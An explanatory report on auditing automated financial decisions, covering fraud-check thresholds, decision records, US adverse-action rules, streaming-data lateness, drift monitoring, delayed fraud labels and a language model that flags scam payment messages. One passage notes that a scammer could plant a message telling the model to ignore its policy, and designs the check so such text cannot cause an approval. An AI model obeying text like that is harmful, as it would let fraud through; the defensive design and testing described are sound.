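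That figure makes it possible to judge the threshold. Assume that a review costs $5 in staff time and customer annoyance, that it catches any fraud, and that the firm loses the full amount of any fraud it approves. At a 4% chance of fraud, a review is worth its cost for any payment above $125. The expected loss on this payment was $60, so it should have gone to review. On a $40 payment with the same score, the expected loss is $1.60, so approving it was sensible. The model may be fine, and the mistake was using one threshold for every amount. The firm could set a separate threshold for each of the four amount bands and still have only 144 cases to check.

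Neither the model's developers nor the people who write the rules would find this fault in their own logs. Solozobov points out that different departments usually own the two parts, and that separate systems log them in different formats and keep the logs for different periods. Retraining the model can also change which payments cross the 0.75 threshold, even if nobody changes the rules, because the new model may give the same payments higher scores. Test results for the old model therefore don't carry over to the new one. Before a release, the firm should run last month's payments through both models and count how many cross the threshold in each direction.

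To judge a case like this one, the decision record needs the following.

| What to store | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Raw inputs, and when each was read | Whether the system had the right facts |
| Feature values, and the version of the code that calculated them | Whether that code worked |
| Model version, and the score before rounding | Whether a re-run gives the same score |
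| Calibration figures at the time | How risky a score of 0.72 was |
| Threshold, version of the rules, and the rule that matched | Whether the check followed its rules |
| Who set the threshold, when and on what evidence | Whether 0.75 was a reasonable choice |
| What happened later, such as a fraud report or an appeal | Whether the decision was right |

The calibration figures and the reasons for the threshold are the same for thousands of payments, so each record only needs a reference to them.

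### Reasons for refusal

In the United States, lenders also need such records to explain refusals. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. Its section on notices to applicants, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires a lender to notify a consumer of its decision within 30 days of a completed application. A lender that refuses must give the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. Writing that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is insufficient.

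The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit scoring system. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average, taken either over applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or over all applicants. Here is a small invented scorecard with a pass mark of 300.

| Factor | This applicant | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
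|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 70 | 85 | 110 |
| Debt relative to income | 45 | 75 | 80 |
| Length of credit history | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| Income | 75 | 73 | 78 |
| Total | 250 | 303 | 343 |

This applicant falls furthest short on debt (30 points) when compared with people near the pass mark, and on missed payments (40 points) when compared with all applicants. The lender may give either answer, though they could lead the applicant to different conclusions about what to fix first. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB thinks listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

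In a hybrid system, the reasons given for a refusal must come from the part that caused it. If a rule automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, the lender must name the bankruptcy. If an applicant passes the score but a member of staff then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed. If the score falls in a grey area and a member of staff then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. A lender that doesn't record which part decided can't write a correct notice. A lender that relies on a credit score from an outside agency can't just copy the agency's list of key factors, because the CFPB doesn't accept that list as a statement of the lender's own reasons.

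A complex model doesn't assign separate points to each feature, so the lender has to calculate how much each one mattered. One popular method, *Shapley values*, starts with a reference applicant, changes one feature at a time to the refused applicant's value, and averages each feature's effect over every possible order. Suppose the reference applicant has a 5% chance of default. High debt alone raises this to 8%, a short credit history alone raises it to 7%, and both together raise it to 20%. Debt adds 3 percentage points if it comes first and 13 if it comes second, an average of 8. Credit history adds 2 or 12, an average of 7. The two averages add up to the full increase of 15 points.

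With 40 features there are about a trillion combinations to evaluate. Some software avoids this by using the structure of the trees, and some tries a random sample of orders. With random sampling, the reasons can vary between runs even though the score is deterministic. Two runs could rank debt and credit history differently, since 8 and 7 are so close. The reasons also depend on the reference applicant, just as the scorecard's reasons depend on which average the lender uses. The lender should therefore store the reasons it sent, the reference applicant and any random seed.

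It is unclear whether Shapley values satisfy Regulation B. The CFPB accepts the two methods for scorecards and any other method with "substantially similar" results, but both scorecard methods assume that each factor has its own points. A lender can at least test whether its stated reasons are accurate. It takes a sample of refused applicants, changes the factors it named to the values of a typical approved applicant, and counts how many would now be approved. If changing randomly chosen factors would get just as many approved, the notices aren't identifying the real reasons.

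In guidance from 2022 and 2023, the CFPB told lenders that they had to give specific reasons even if a "black-box" model made those reasons hard to identify. The CFPB withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not change the regulation, which still requires specific reasons and has no exception for complex models.

A CFPB rule of 22 April 2026 made three changes to Regulation B, none of them to refusal notices, according to the bureau's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*. The most important for learned scores is that the regulation no longer recognises *disparate impact*, which is liability for a practice that looks neutral but has unequal effects on protected groups. The other two narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on 21 July, but it is unclear whether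 courts will agree with the bureau, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such lawsuit.

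A lender would be unwise to stop comparing outcomes between groups while the courts decide. The reasons given for individual refusals can all be accurate and lawful even if the model treats one group worse overall, and only comparing many decisions would show this.

### Apple Card: analysing stored decisions

New York's financial regulator ran both kinds of check after complaints about Apple Card, the credit card Apple launched with Goldman Sachs in August 2019. That November, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. Apple's co-founder reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's.

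For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services analyzed nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers, made between the card's launch and the first complaints. The department used statistical regression to compare women and men while accounting for differences in their credit records. It found similar outcomes for women and men with equivalent credit characteristics, and no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through disparate impact. It also asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decisions about the people who had complained to the department. In every case the bank identified the factors responsible, such as income, debt or missed payments, and the decisions appeared consistent with its credit policy.

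None of this would have been possible if the bank had stored only the limits it offered. But applicants couldn't get the same explanations, because the law required lenders to explain refusals but not the size of a credit limit. At first, customers also had to wait six months before they could appeal.

Because the regression compared people with equivalent credit histories, it treated differences in credit history as legitimate and couldn't show whether they were fair. In some of the couples who complained, for example, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, so only that spouse built up a credit history from it. The department didn't claim that the regression showed such differences were fair. It wrote that unequal access to credit was a systemic problem, and that both credit scoring and the laws against discrimination needed strengthening.

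Within days, Goldman Sachs also reviewed the files of the entrepreneur's wife and the co-founder's wife again and raised their limits to match their husbands'. So the investigation is good evidence that the bank followed its policy, but much weaker evidence that the policy set sensible limits.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even a lender that can explain all its decisions may struggle to justify using one model instead of another. Two models can be equally accurate but disagree about many individuals, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. For example, two models might each make the right decision for 9,000 of 10,000 past applicants. If both are wrong about the same 600 people, each is also wrong about 400 people the other gets right, so they disagree about 800 applicants. For that 8%, the decision depends on which model the lender happened to choose.

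The models may differ only in the random numbers that the training software started from. Once the lender has frozen one of them, the system is deterministic, and a re-run will reproduce each decision. No test of the running system will reveal the element of chance introduced during training.

To measure the problem, a lender can train 20 models that differ only in the random seed, keep those with practically the same accuracy, and count how many would refuse each applicant. The lender doesn't need to know who repaid to count disagreements, so the method also works for refused applicants. If the models split 11 to 9, the lender has little basis for refusing that person on one model's output. It could ask for more information or have an employee decide. Averaging the 20 scores also makes the decision depend less on a single seed, although the average is one more model to validate.

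Every cut-off is arbitrary to some extent, including the payment check's $500, but somebody chose $500 and can be asked to defend it, which is not true of the effects of a random seed. Multiplicity also gives lenders a useful option. If one of the equally accurate models refuses far fewer creditworthy women, the lender can use it without losing accuracy, and would find it hard to justify choosing another.

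### Which systems the model-risk guidance covers

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2), which covers how US banks validate models like these. It divides validation into three parts. A bank examines whether the model's design makes sense, compares its outputs with actual outcomes, and keeps monitoring it as customers and markets change. How much validation a model needs depends on its purpose and on how much the bank's decisions rely on it.

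The new guidance is looser than the 2011 version it replaced. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the old guidance told banks to review each model at least once a year, while the new one sets no schedule. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

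The guidance excludes purely rule-based processes as well as generative and agentic AI, so it covers only the middle of the sequence from fixed rules to agents. If a bank used a rule like Michigan's wage averaging, the guidance probably wouldn't cover it, however much harm it did, because the definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic. If an agent looked up a credit score before deciding on a loan, the guidance would apply to the score but not to the agent.

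The definition is less clear about hybrid systems. It excludes rules only if no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins their design or use. A threshold such as 0.75 is a rule, but a bank that chose it from calibration figures has used statistical theory. The safer reading is that the threshold is part of the model. A bank that validated only the score would miss faults like the one in the $1,500 payment.

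For systems outside the guidance, the regulators leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. They announced in April that they would ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents. In July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

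## Deciding on live data: payment fraud

A thief with a stolen card often makes several payments quickly, before the owner notices. To catch this, the payment firm adds a rule that sends a payment to review if the check would otherwise approve it and the card has made more than four payments in ten minutes, including the current one.

The rule adds one yes-or-no fact, so the 144 cases become 288. The check declines 24, sends 221 to review and approves the same 43 as before. A program can still run all 288, and every "never approve" claim still holds, as it did when the firm added the score. But each case in the printout starts from a given count, which in the live system depends on which payment records have arrived when the check reads it. The count can therefore differ between two runs with the same rules and the same payment.

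### When a payment happened and when its record arrived

Apache Flink is open-source software for running calculations on events as they arrive. Flink's *Streaming Analytics* distinguishes *event time*, when something happened according to the device that recorded it, from *processing time*, when a particular machine handles the record. A payment made at 12:09:00 might reach the counter a tenth of a second later or, if a network link fails, twenty minutes later. Records can also arrive out of order.

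Counting by processing time is faster, but according to Apache Flink, it gives non-deterministic results and can't handle historic data correctly. For example, if the counter stops for half an hour and then catches up within seconds, a customer who made six payments in that half hour appears to have made them all at once.

Counting by event time avoids this problem if every record has arrived, but a program can't be sure when that has happened. If it receives an event from second 4 and then one from second 2, it can't tell whether one from second 1 is still on its way. Flink uses *watermarks*, which are markers in the stream indicating that it is probably complete up to a given time. An event is *late* if it arrives after a watermark that should have covered it. Developers can set a shorter wait to get answers sooner, but more records will be missing. Apache Flink's *Timely Stream Processing*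 accepts that, because programs can't wait forever, there is a limit to how deterministic event-time programs can be.

The firm also has to choose a *window*, the stretch of time over which it counts. Tumbling windows follow one another without overlapping, as with 12:00 to 12:10 and 12:10 to 12:20. A thief could make four payments at 12:08 and four more at 12:11, and neither window would contain more than four. Sliding windows overlap, so they catch more of these bursts, but Flink copies each event into every window that contains it. The payment check needs a window that ends at the payment it is deciding on.

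Flink drops late events from its windows by default. A developer can instead send them to a separate stream, or allow a period in which each late event makes Flink recalculate the window. Recalculating works well for an hourly sales report, but it can't undo a payment approval. The firm might still refund the payment or stop the next one. Instant bank transfers leave even less room for correction. Abolfadl (2026) notes in *KONTOGRAPH* that an EU regulation requires them to finish within ten seconds, which removed the delay that once let banks recall money after confirming a fraud.

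### Counting each payment once

A counter can also overcount. Suppose it crashes at 12:08 and restarts from a copy of its state saved at 12:06. It rereads the last two minutes of records, and if the saved state already includes some of them, it counts those payments twice. A customer with four payments then appears to have five and has to wait for a review.

*Exactly-once processing* prevents this. The name is misleading because Flink may process an event several times after a crash, but the event affects the stored state only once, according to Apache Flink's *Fault Tolerance via State Snapshots*. To extend this guarantee to the whole system, the source must be able to resend old records, and the receiving system must either accept results in all-or-nothing batches or ignore repeats. Otherwise, the review team could get the same payment twice. The firm also has to turn this protection on,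 because Flink doesn't save snapshots by default, according to Apache Flink's *Stateful Stream Processing*.

An engineer can test this by stopping the counter partway through a stored day of payments, restarting it, and comparing the final counts with those from an uninterrupted run. A counter can pass this test and still have the wrong counts at the moment of decision. Flink will count a late record exactly once, but the check may already have approved the payment. And if a shop's terminal sends one payment twice under two identifiers, Flink will count it twice.

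### A fifth payment that counts as four

A customer makes five $60 payments from their home country, on a known device and an old account, all with low fraud scores. One program applies the rules, and a separate one keeps the counts. The check reads the count 0.2 seconds after each payment.

| Payment | Event time | Delay before the record reaches the counter | Count the check reads |
|---|---|---|---|
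| 1 | 12:00:10 | 0.1 seconds | 1 |
| 2 | 12:02:45 | 0.1 seconds | 2 |
| 3 | 12:05:20 | 0.1 seconds | 3 |
| 4 | 12:07:30 | 0.1 seconds | 4 |
| 5 | 12:09:00 | 0.9 seconds | 4 |

The check approves the fifth payment. A month later an auditor re-runs it on the complete log, counts five payments and gets "review". The check had applied its rule correctly to the count available at the time, although the audit result makes it look as if it broke the rule. In the notation d = f(x, v, u), u is the set of records that had arrived by 12:09:00.2.

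The fix here is easy because the check already has the payment it is deciding, so it can count the earlier payments and add one. That doesn't help if the late record belongs to payment 3, perhaps because that payment went through another data centre. To find out how much lateness matters, an engineer can take a stored day of payments, delay a random 1% of the records by a few seconds, and count how many outcomes change.

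The firm can deal with the mismatch in three ways.

| Remedy | Count for payment 5 | What it can prove | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the value that the check read | 4 | The check followed its rules | Storage for every feature of every payment |
| Recalculate from the complete log | 5 | What the count should have been | Keeping the log, and the code that calculates the count |
| Rebuild the counter as it was at that moment | 4 | Why the check read 4, and the value of any other feature at the time | Old snapshots, the order in which records arrived, and old software that still runs |

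Storing the values takes little space. At 8 bytes each, 40 features take 320 bytes per payment, or 320 megabytes a day for a million payments. Stripe's *How we built it*, from 2023, describes a model that assessed more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment in under 100 milliseconds. Storing a thousand values per payment would take about 8 gigabytes a day at the same volume. But re-running decisions on stored values doesn't check whether those values were correct, so a broken counter that always returned 4 would pass every re-run.

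Rebuilding can show why the count was 4, but it is much harder. A Flink snapshot contains the counts and a pointer to the last record read from each source. In principle, the firm could restore a snapshot from 12:05, feed in the records that arrived before the check read the counter, and get 4. But automatic snapshots are meant for crash recovery, so Flink keeps only the most recent ones while a job runs and deletes them when someone cancels it. The firm would have to arrange to keep them. It would also need to store, with each decision, the counter's position in the log when the check read it, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the fifth record came just before the reading or just after.

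The cheapest combination that gives a firm useful proof is to store the values for every payment, keep the raw log with both event and arrival times, and recalculate a sample of counts each day. The share of sampled payments for which the stored and recalculated counts lead to different outcomes shows how often late data changes a decision. The firm can reserve rebuilding for serious incidents if it has kept what rebuilding requires.

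### Feature stores and information from the future

Firms often keep these values in a *feature store*, which calculates features and supplies them both to the live model and to the engineers who train its successor. Stripe's *Shepherd* describes one built with software from Airbnb and used for a fraud model with more than 200 features. The store uses Flink to update feature values, and 99% of updates take effect within 150 milliseconds. Calculating more in advance makes lookups faster but can leave the values older, so Stripe has to balance freshness against lookup time.

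To speed up lookups, the store holds subtotals, which Stripe calls tiles, instead of individual events. An auditor can't tell from a subtotal which payments it includes, so a firm with this design still needs the raw log.

Late records also make training data differ from live data. Suppose the firm trains its next model on counts from the complete log. A typical burst of fraud has a count of 5 in the training data, but in live use the model will often read 4 because a record is late, and so underestimate the risk. Stripe reduced a similar mismatch by simulating the delays of its slower data in the training set. The payment firm could train on the values it stored at decision time, which already reflect the delays.

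Training data can also contain information from the future. If a feature counts refused payments on a card and the calculation accidentally includes refusals made after the fraud, the model will look excellent in tests and do much worse in use. Abolfadl states the requirement as a formula. For an event e at time t in a stream E, a feature f must satisfy

f(e, E) = f(e, {e′ in E : time of e′ < t})

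Removing everything at or after t must not change the value. To test this, his software replaces those events with different ones and checks that no earlier value changes. It found three faults that people reviewing the code had missed. One gave every account a history of one payment before it had made any. Another mixed up the payments an account had sent with those it had received. The third included payments from the same millisecond as the one being examined. The work used 1.56 million simulated payments, but the same test would work on real ones.

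The formula uses event time, so it doesn't solve the lateness problem. If payment 3's record arrives late, the formula still includes it in the count for payment 5, because payment 3 happened first. For training data to match the count the live check used, the formula must include only records that reached the counter before the check read it.

### Stale data and missed fraud

A late record spoils a count for a second or so, but a stuck data feed can spoil a feature for days. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov sets out five stages by which this leads to losses that nobody notices. Applied to the payment check, they are:

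1. The table of recent refusals stops refreshing. Its values are a day old but still in the right format, so they pass validation.
2. A payment that should score 0.85 scores 0.62, so the check approves it instead of sending it to review.
3. The record looks just like the record of a good payment. A review would have left a case file and a wrongful decline might have led to a complaint, but a wrongful approval leaves neither.
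4. More frauds get through while average scores and approval rates hardly move.
5. Losses build up until a complaint, an audit or a pattern in some other system exposes the fault.

The chain is a reasoned argument and the scores are illustrative, but each step is plausible in a working system. Solozobov notes that wrongful declines can disappear in the same way if the people affected have no practical means of appeal.

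Fraud reports could take months to expose the problem, so the firm also needs monitors that work without known outcomes. These often compare a feature's current distribution with an earlier one. A popular measure is the population stability index, PSI = Σ (a − b) × ln(a/b), where a and b are the current and earlier shares of payments in each band of the feature's values. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) describes an alarm level of 0.2 as a common industry rule of thumb.

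An alarm set at that level can miss a serious failure of a rule that rarely fires. Suppose 0.5% of the firm's payments normally have a count above four, and late records reduce this to 0.25%. The index is 0.0025 × ln(2) for the upper band plus almost nothing for the lower one, or about 0.0017. The rule now catches only half the payments it should, but the index is less than a hundredth of the alarm level. Counting how often the rule fires works much better. On 100,000 payments a day, a fall from 500 reviews to 250 is far outside ordinary variation.

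| Monitor | Stuck or missing data | Counts swapped between customers | New fraud that looks like normal payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of each feature | Catches large faults | Misses | Misses |
| How often each rule fires | Catches if the rule uses the data | Misses | Misses |
| Time since each table last refreshed | Catches stuck tables | Misses | Misses |
| Comparing sampled values with the source system | Catches | Catches | Misses |
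| Disagreement between different models | May catch | May catch | May catch, unless all the models fail alike |
| Investigating a random sample of approvals | Catches, slowly | Catches, slowly | Catches, slowly |

The middle column shows how data can be corrupted without changing its overall distribution. If a fault gives every customer somebody else's count, every customer's count may be wrong even though the full set of counts is unchanged. Monitors that check several features together are more likely to detect this, because a customer's count would no longer fit their other features.

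Solozobov tested four label-free monitors on 1.37 million LendingClub loans. When he changed the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of the loans without touching their features, the monitors' readings didn't change, because the monitors don't use outcomes. Ordinary changes in who was borrowing, however, set off two of the monitors in 2009 and all four in every year from 2012 to 2018. He had deliberately left the model unchanged since 2008 as a stress test, but an alarm that stays on for seven years still doesn't help anyone decide when to act.

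The firm can check its own monitors by feeding day-old values or swapped counts into a test copy of the system and seeing which alarms go off, and how soon.

### Evidence that expires

According to Solozobov, a firm waits 30 to 180 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, because customers have to notice the charge, dispute it and wait for a decision. Some systems use a shorter cut-off. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) cites the assumption that a card payment was genuine if nobody has reported it within several days. This cut-off gives the firm results sooner, but it counts any fraud reported later as a correct approval.

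Suppose outcomes take 60 days and the firm releases a new model every week. The firm gets the last outcomes for the first version on day 67, when the tenth version is already running. If a random sample of 3,000 of the first version's decisions contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 0.1%, but by then that version has been out of use for two months.

Some of this evidence can carry over. If the new version is wrong about a payment, either the old version was wrong too or the two disagree. So, on the same payments,

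error rate of the new version ≤ error rate of the old version + share of payments on which they disagree

If each release changes 0.2% of decisions, the bound for the tenth version is 0.1% + 9 × 0.2% = 1.9%, nineteen times the original. The firm can get a tighter bound by running the first and tenth versions on the same payments, because some of the changes will have cancelled out. If the two versions disagree on 0.7% of payments, the bound is 0.8%, which is a good reason to keep old versions working.

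A release can also change decisions without retraining. Abolfadl converted a model to another file format, and the average score moved by less than one ten-millionth. But the new format rounded numbers differently and the threshold was very low, so 774 of 303,129 decisions changed and alerts rose by 12%. The firm should therefore compare decisions, not average scores, before treating a converted model as the same version.

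The payments also change. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the delay before outcomes arrive by the time over which the underlying pattern changes. At a ratio of 0.25, the outcomes still describe the pattern the model faces. If fraudsters change their methods over a month and outcomes take 60 days to arrive, the ratio is 2, and the old pattern has gone by the time the outcomes arrive.

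Outcomes that never arrive are worse than late ones. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), the estimated error rate is only out of date if the delay is unrelated to the decision or the outcome, but it is biased if the firm never learns what would have happened to the payments it stopped. Missed crimes cause a similar bias. In Abolfadl's simulation, a criminal payment counted as confirmed only if an older rule system flagged it and an investigator agreed. Only 14.5% of the criminal payments had a confirmed label, and the data recorded as legitimate any payment the old system had never flagged. The 14.5% figure depends on how he built the simulation, and a real bank couldn't calculate its own.

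A lender can make a few random loans to applicants it would have refused, but a payment firm has less freedom. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) points out that a firm can't deliberately let a known attack through to collect data. The firm could approve a random sample of doubtful payments under $50. A sample of 1,000 would cost at most $50,000, but it would provide no data on large frauds.

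### Ant International's fraud model

A 2026 trial at Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, shows how much an operator can learn despite these delays. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a model that reads up to 300 of a user's past transactions and returns a risk score. Fraud labels are scarce, so the company first trained the model on 24.5 million unlabeled histories. For each history, the model had to pick the real continuation from several with similar amounts, timing and numbers of payments. Each payment business then adapted its own copy using the labels it had.

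The whole decision has to finish within 250 milliseconds, so the system cannot wait for a record that is a second late. Retrieving the history takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and the model takes 47 on average and 80 or more in the slowest 1% of cases.

From 8 June to 14 October 2026, Ant randomly assigned about 28.2 million transactions to the new model or to one of two alternatives. This was 30% of the platform's traffic, which implies a total of roughly 730,000 transactions a day. Measured by value, the rate of *chargebacks* (payments reversed after a dispute) was 37.7% lower with the new model than with one of the alternatives, an older model that the company refitted repeatedly.

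A blocked payment can't produce a chargeback, so Ant couldn't use chargebacks to check whether a block was correct. For small and medium-sized merchants, it therefore had all three models score payments for the first eight weeks without blocking any. Ant then checked how much of the fraud was among the 0.5% of payments that each model rated riskiest, and found 29.8% for the new model and 7.4% for the older one. Even the better model, if it had blocked that 0.5%, would have let through about 70% of the known fraud, leaving records that look like correct approvals.

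From 3 August the models made real decisions. When the researchers counted the losses on 25 October, those payments were between 11 and 83 days old. More chargebacks were probably still to come, which would make the absolute loss rates too low. The comparison between models is more reliable, because the company assigned payments at random and all three models had the same follow-up. For these merchants, the estimated reduction in chargebacks was 28%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 42%. The new model's advantage will shrink as more reports come in if the frauds it misses take longer to discover.

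A model in use can also rely on data that is months old. The histories for the shared part of this model ended on 1 March, more than three months before the model began scoring payments for these merchants and five months before it could stop one.

### Fraudsters who adapt and models that keep learning

Fraudsters notice which payments are refused and adapt. Han and colleagues describe a user whose first payment failed, whose next attempt used a new card on the same device, and whose third used a new card and a new device. The third attempt went through, two minutes after the first. The payment check's new rule counts payments by card, so it would have counted one payment each time. A count by internet address would have reached three, still below the limit. A thief who works out the limit can make four payments, wait ten minutes and start again, for up to 576 payments a day on one card.

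Other fraudsters use "account warming", making ordinary-looking payments for some time before using the account for fraud. This would defeat the payment check's rule about accounts under 30 days old. A monitor that tracks distributions also has little to detect, because a warmed account looks normal.

Operators therefore keep updating their models. Stripe's *Machine Learning Engineer, Radar*, a job advertisement, mentions more than ten real-time fraud models that "must constantly evolve". Training speed is no longer the main obstacle, since by 2023 Stripe had cut training time for its main fraud model to under two hours. Ant International also trains on artificial examples of fraud. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that infers fraudsters' strategies from past attacks and generates new examples.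 In a 30-day trial, adding these examples to the training data raised the share of fraud caught by one detector from 40.7% to 43.9%, and by another from 41.8% to 44.6%. Because the examples are based on past attacks, they may help less against an entirely new method.

*When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model keeps making decisions on changed data until its replacement is ready. Some systems shorten this gap through online learning, which adjusts the model after every new outcome. The version v then changes continually, so replaying a decision requires the weights the model had when it made that decision. Ant's model has 93 million weights, which would take about 370 megabytes at 4 bytes each. Saving them every hour would need 3.3 terabytes a year, which is practical, but saving them after each of a million daily updates would not be. The firm could instead store each update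 in order and repeat the learning from a saved starting point, if the learning procedure is deterministic.

Keeping learning separate from deciding is easier. *SR-Fraud* (2026) uses a frozen model to assess difficult payments, while a separate offline process writes corrections to a small store that adjusts the scores. If the firm numbers every state of that store, it can again identify the version behind each decision. Online learning also gives patient fraudsters another way to avoid detection, because the harmless payments they first make to build an account's history may teach the model that such accounts are safe.

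### The case for updating quickly

A fraud team could fairly object that evidence about an old model doesn't help a customer who has just lost money. Suppose a frozen model lets through $100,000 of fraud in its first week and 5% more each week as fraudsters learn its weaknesses, while weekly updates would hold the loss at $100,000 a week. Freezing the model for nine weeks to wait for outcomes would let the firm test it well, but customers would lose about $200,000 more to fraud.

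Ant's trial supports part of this argument. The new model greatly reduced losses, and rejecting it because the old one had a longer record would have been a mistake. But the trial doesn't show that frequent updating helps. The company kept refitting the older model, which still performed worse than a model whose shared part was trained on histories that ended months earlier. A firm that wants to justify weekly releases needs to compare them with monthly ones on randomly assigned payments.

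Such a comparison also preserves some evidence. If the firm leaves 5% of payments on an older version, it keeps collecting outcomes for that version and can return to it when an update goes wrong. The customers in that 5% may suffer more fraud, so the share should be small and the firm should end the comparison once the difference is clear.

The limits outside the model still hold when the model is updated. A cap on the total value approved each day applies to every version, and the proof about large payments from higher-risk countries on new devices remains valid as long as the country and device lookups are correct. The firm can update the model every day without retesting those limits, provided that the release can't change the rules that enforce them.

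## Letting a language model apply a written policy: content moderation

Some fraud leaves no trace in the card, the device or the payment count. A scammer posing as a police officer can talk a customer into sending the money themselves, from a known device and an old account. The message attached to the payment may be the only clue, so the payment firm has a language model read each message under a short policy:

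> Flag the message if it suggests that someone claiming to be from the police, a bank or a tax office told the customer to pay. Do not flag ordinary payments to those bodies.

A flag sends a payment to review if the check would otherwise approve it. The 288 cases become 576, of which the check declines 48, sends 485 to review and approves 43. Like the score rule, the new rule can only turn an approval into a review, so every "never approve" claim still holds, even if a scammer dictates a message telling the model to ignore its policy. The worst result is a missing flag. The surrounding code should treat any unexpected answer as a flag, so that the model can't add a fourth outcome.

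A compliance officer who could not interpret the fraud model's weights can read this policy and change it in a minute. Changing a trained classifier takes much longer because, as OpenAI explains, it learns from thousands of labelled examples without access to the policy behind the labels, so a new policy requires new examples and retraining. Sigma's engineers could also change policies within minutes, but they had to write them in Haskell.

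### Readable but not enumerable

A rule engine executes the written rules directly, whereas a language model takes the policy as part of its input and its weights determine the output. The firm can't list every case, because ten-word messages from a vocabulary of 10,000 words already give 10^40 possibilities. Firms can prove some properties of scorecards and tree ensembles, but they have no practical way to prove a claim like "the model follows this sentence".

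Some models depend on the policy text much less than their users would expect. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took conversations that violated a written policy and deleted only the violated rules, so that the right answer became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% if it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers built to apply custom policies, changed its verdict only 36% of the time. Shuffling the rules also cut DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points. All the models tested were small, and larger ones may do better, but the result is a good reason not to trust a model to apply a policy just because its developers built it to do so.

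Ordinary accuracy scores can hide this fault. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired the same images with different policies. For example, a medical education site might allow a nude image that a family site blocks. The study scored each model on single cases and on flips, where the correct decision changes with the policy. Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 51% of single cases right but scored only 2.4 out of 100 on flips. GPT-5.4 scored 68% and 45.5. Human reviewers got 89% of single cases right. The researchers' own model, trained on pairs like these, scored 78% and 72.1, so training helps a good deal.

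The payment firm can build a similar test from borderline messages.

| What the tester changes | Example | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Send the same request again | Same answer |
| The wording of the policy | Write "mark as suspicious" instead of "flag", or swap the two sentences | Same answer |
| The meaning of the policy | Delete "or a tax office" | The flag on a fake tax demand disappears |
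| The meaning of the message | Change "the tax officer who rang said to pay today" to "my tax adviser said to pay today" | The flag disappears |

In the last two rows, the model should get credit only if it judges both versions of a message correctly, because a model that flags everything gets half of the individual messages right but none of the pairs.

The first row gives a baseline. If repeated requests disagree on 1% of messages and paraphrased policies disagree on 5%, most of the 5% comes from the wording. If 300 paraphrase tests produce no change, the usual upper bound on the rate of change is 1%, but it covers only paraphrases like the ones tested. An engineer's paraphrases aren't a random sample of what the legal department will write next year, so every edit to the policy needs a new version number and another run of the test.

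It makes more sense for the firm to keep structured facts in the table and give the model only the text. The table already gives the right answers. If the firm rewrote its eight rows as prose for the model to apply, it could test all 72 cases, since it knows the right outcomes, but it would have to repeat the test after every rewording.

### Why identical requests can get different answers

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It scores every possible token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, so identical requests should get identical answers, but they often don't because of the same rounding that can make two servers calculate different fraud scores for one payment.

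Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, so the 0.4 disappears. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to make 0.8, then adds that to 100, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101.

The order of addition depends on how many requests the computer is handling. Servers process several users' requests together in a *batch*. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding four numbers, a, b, c and d. When the chip handles a single request, it has spare processors, so one adds a and b while another adds c and d, giving (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four requests, there is enough work for each processor to do whole sums by itself, giving ((a + b) + c) + d.

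Here is what this could do to the scores of two tokens on the three-digit computer.

| Token | Numbers to add | Score when alone | Score in a batch of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flag" | 100, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 101 | 100 |
| "pass" | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 100 | 100 | 101 |

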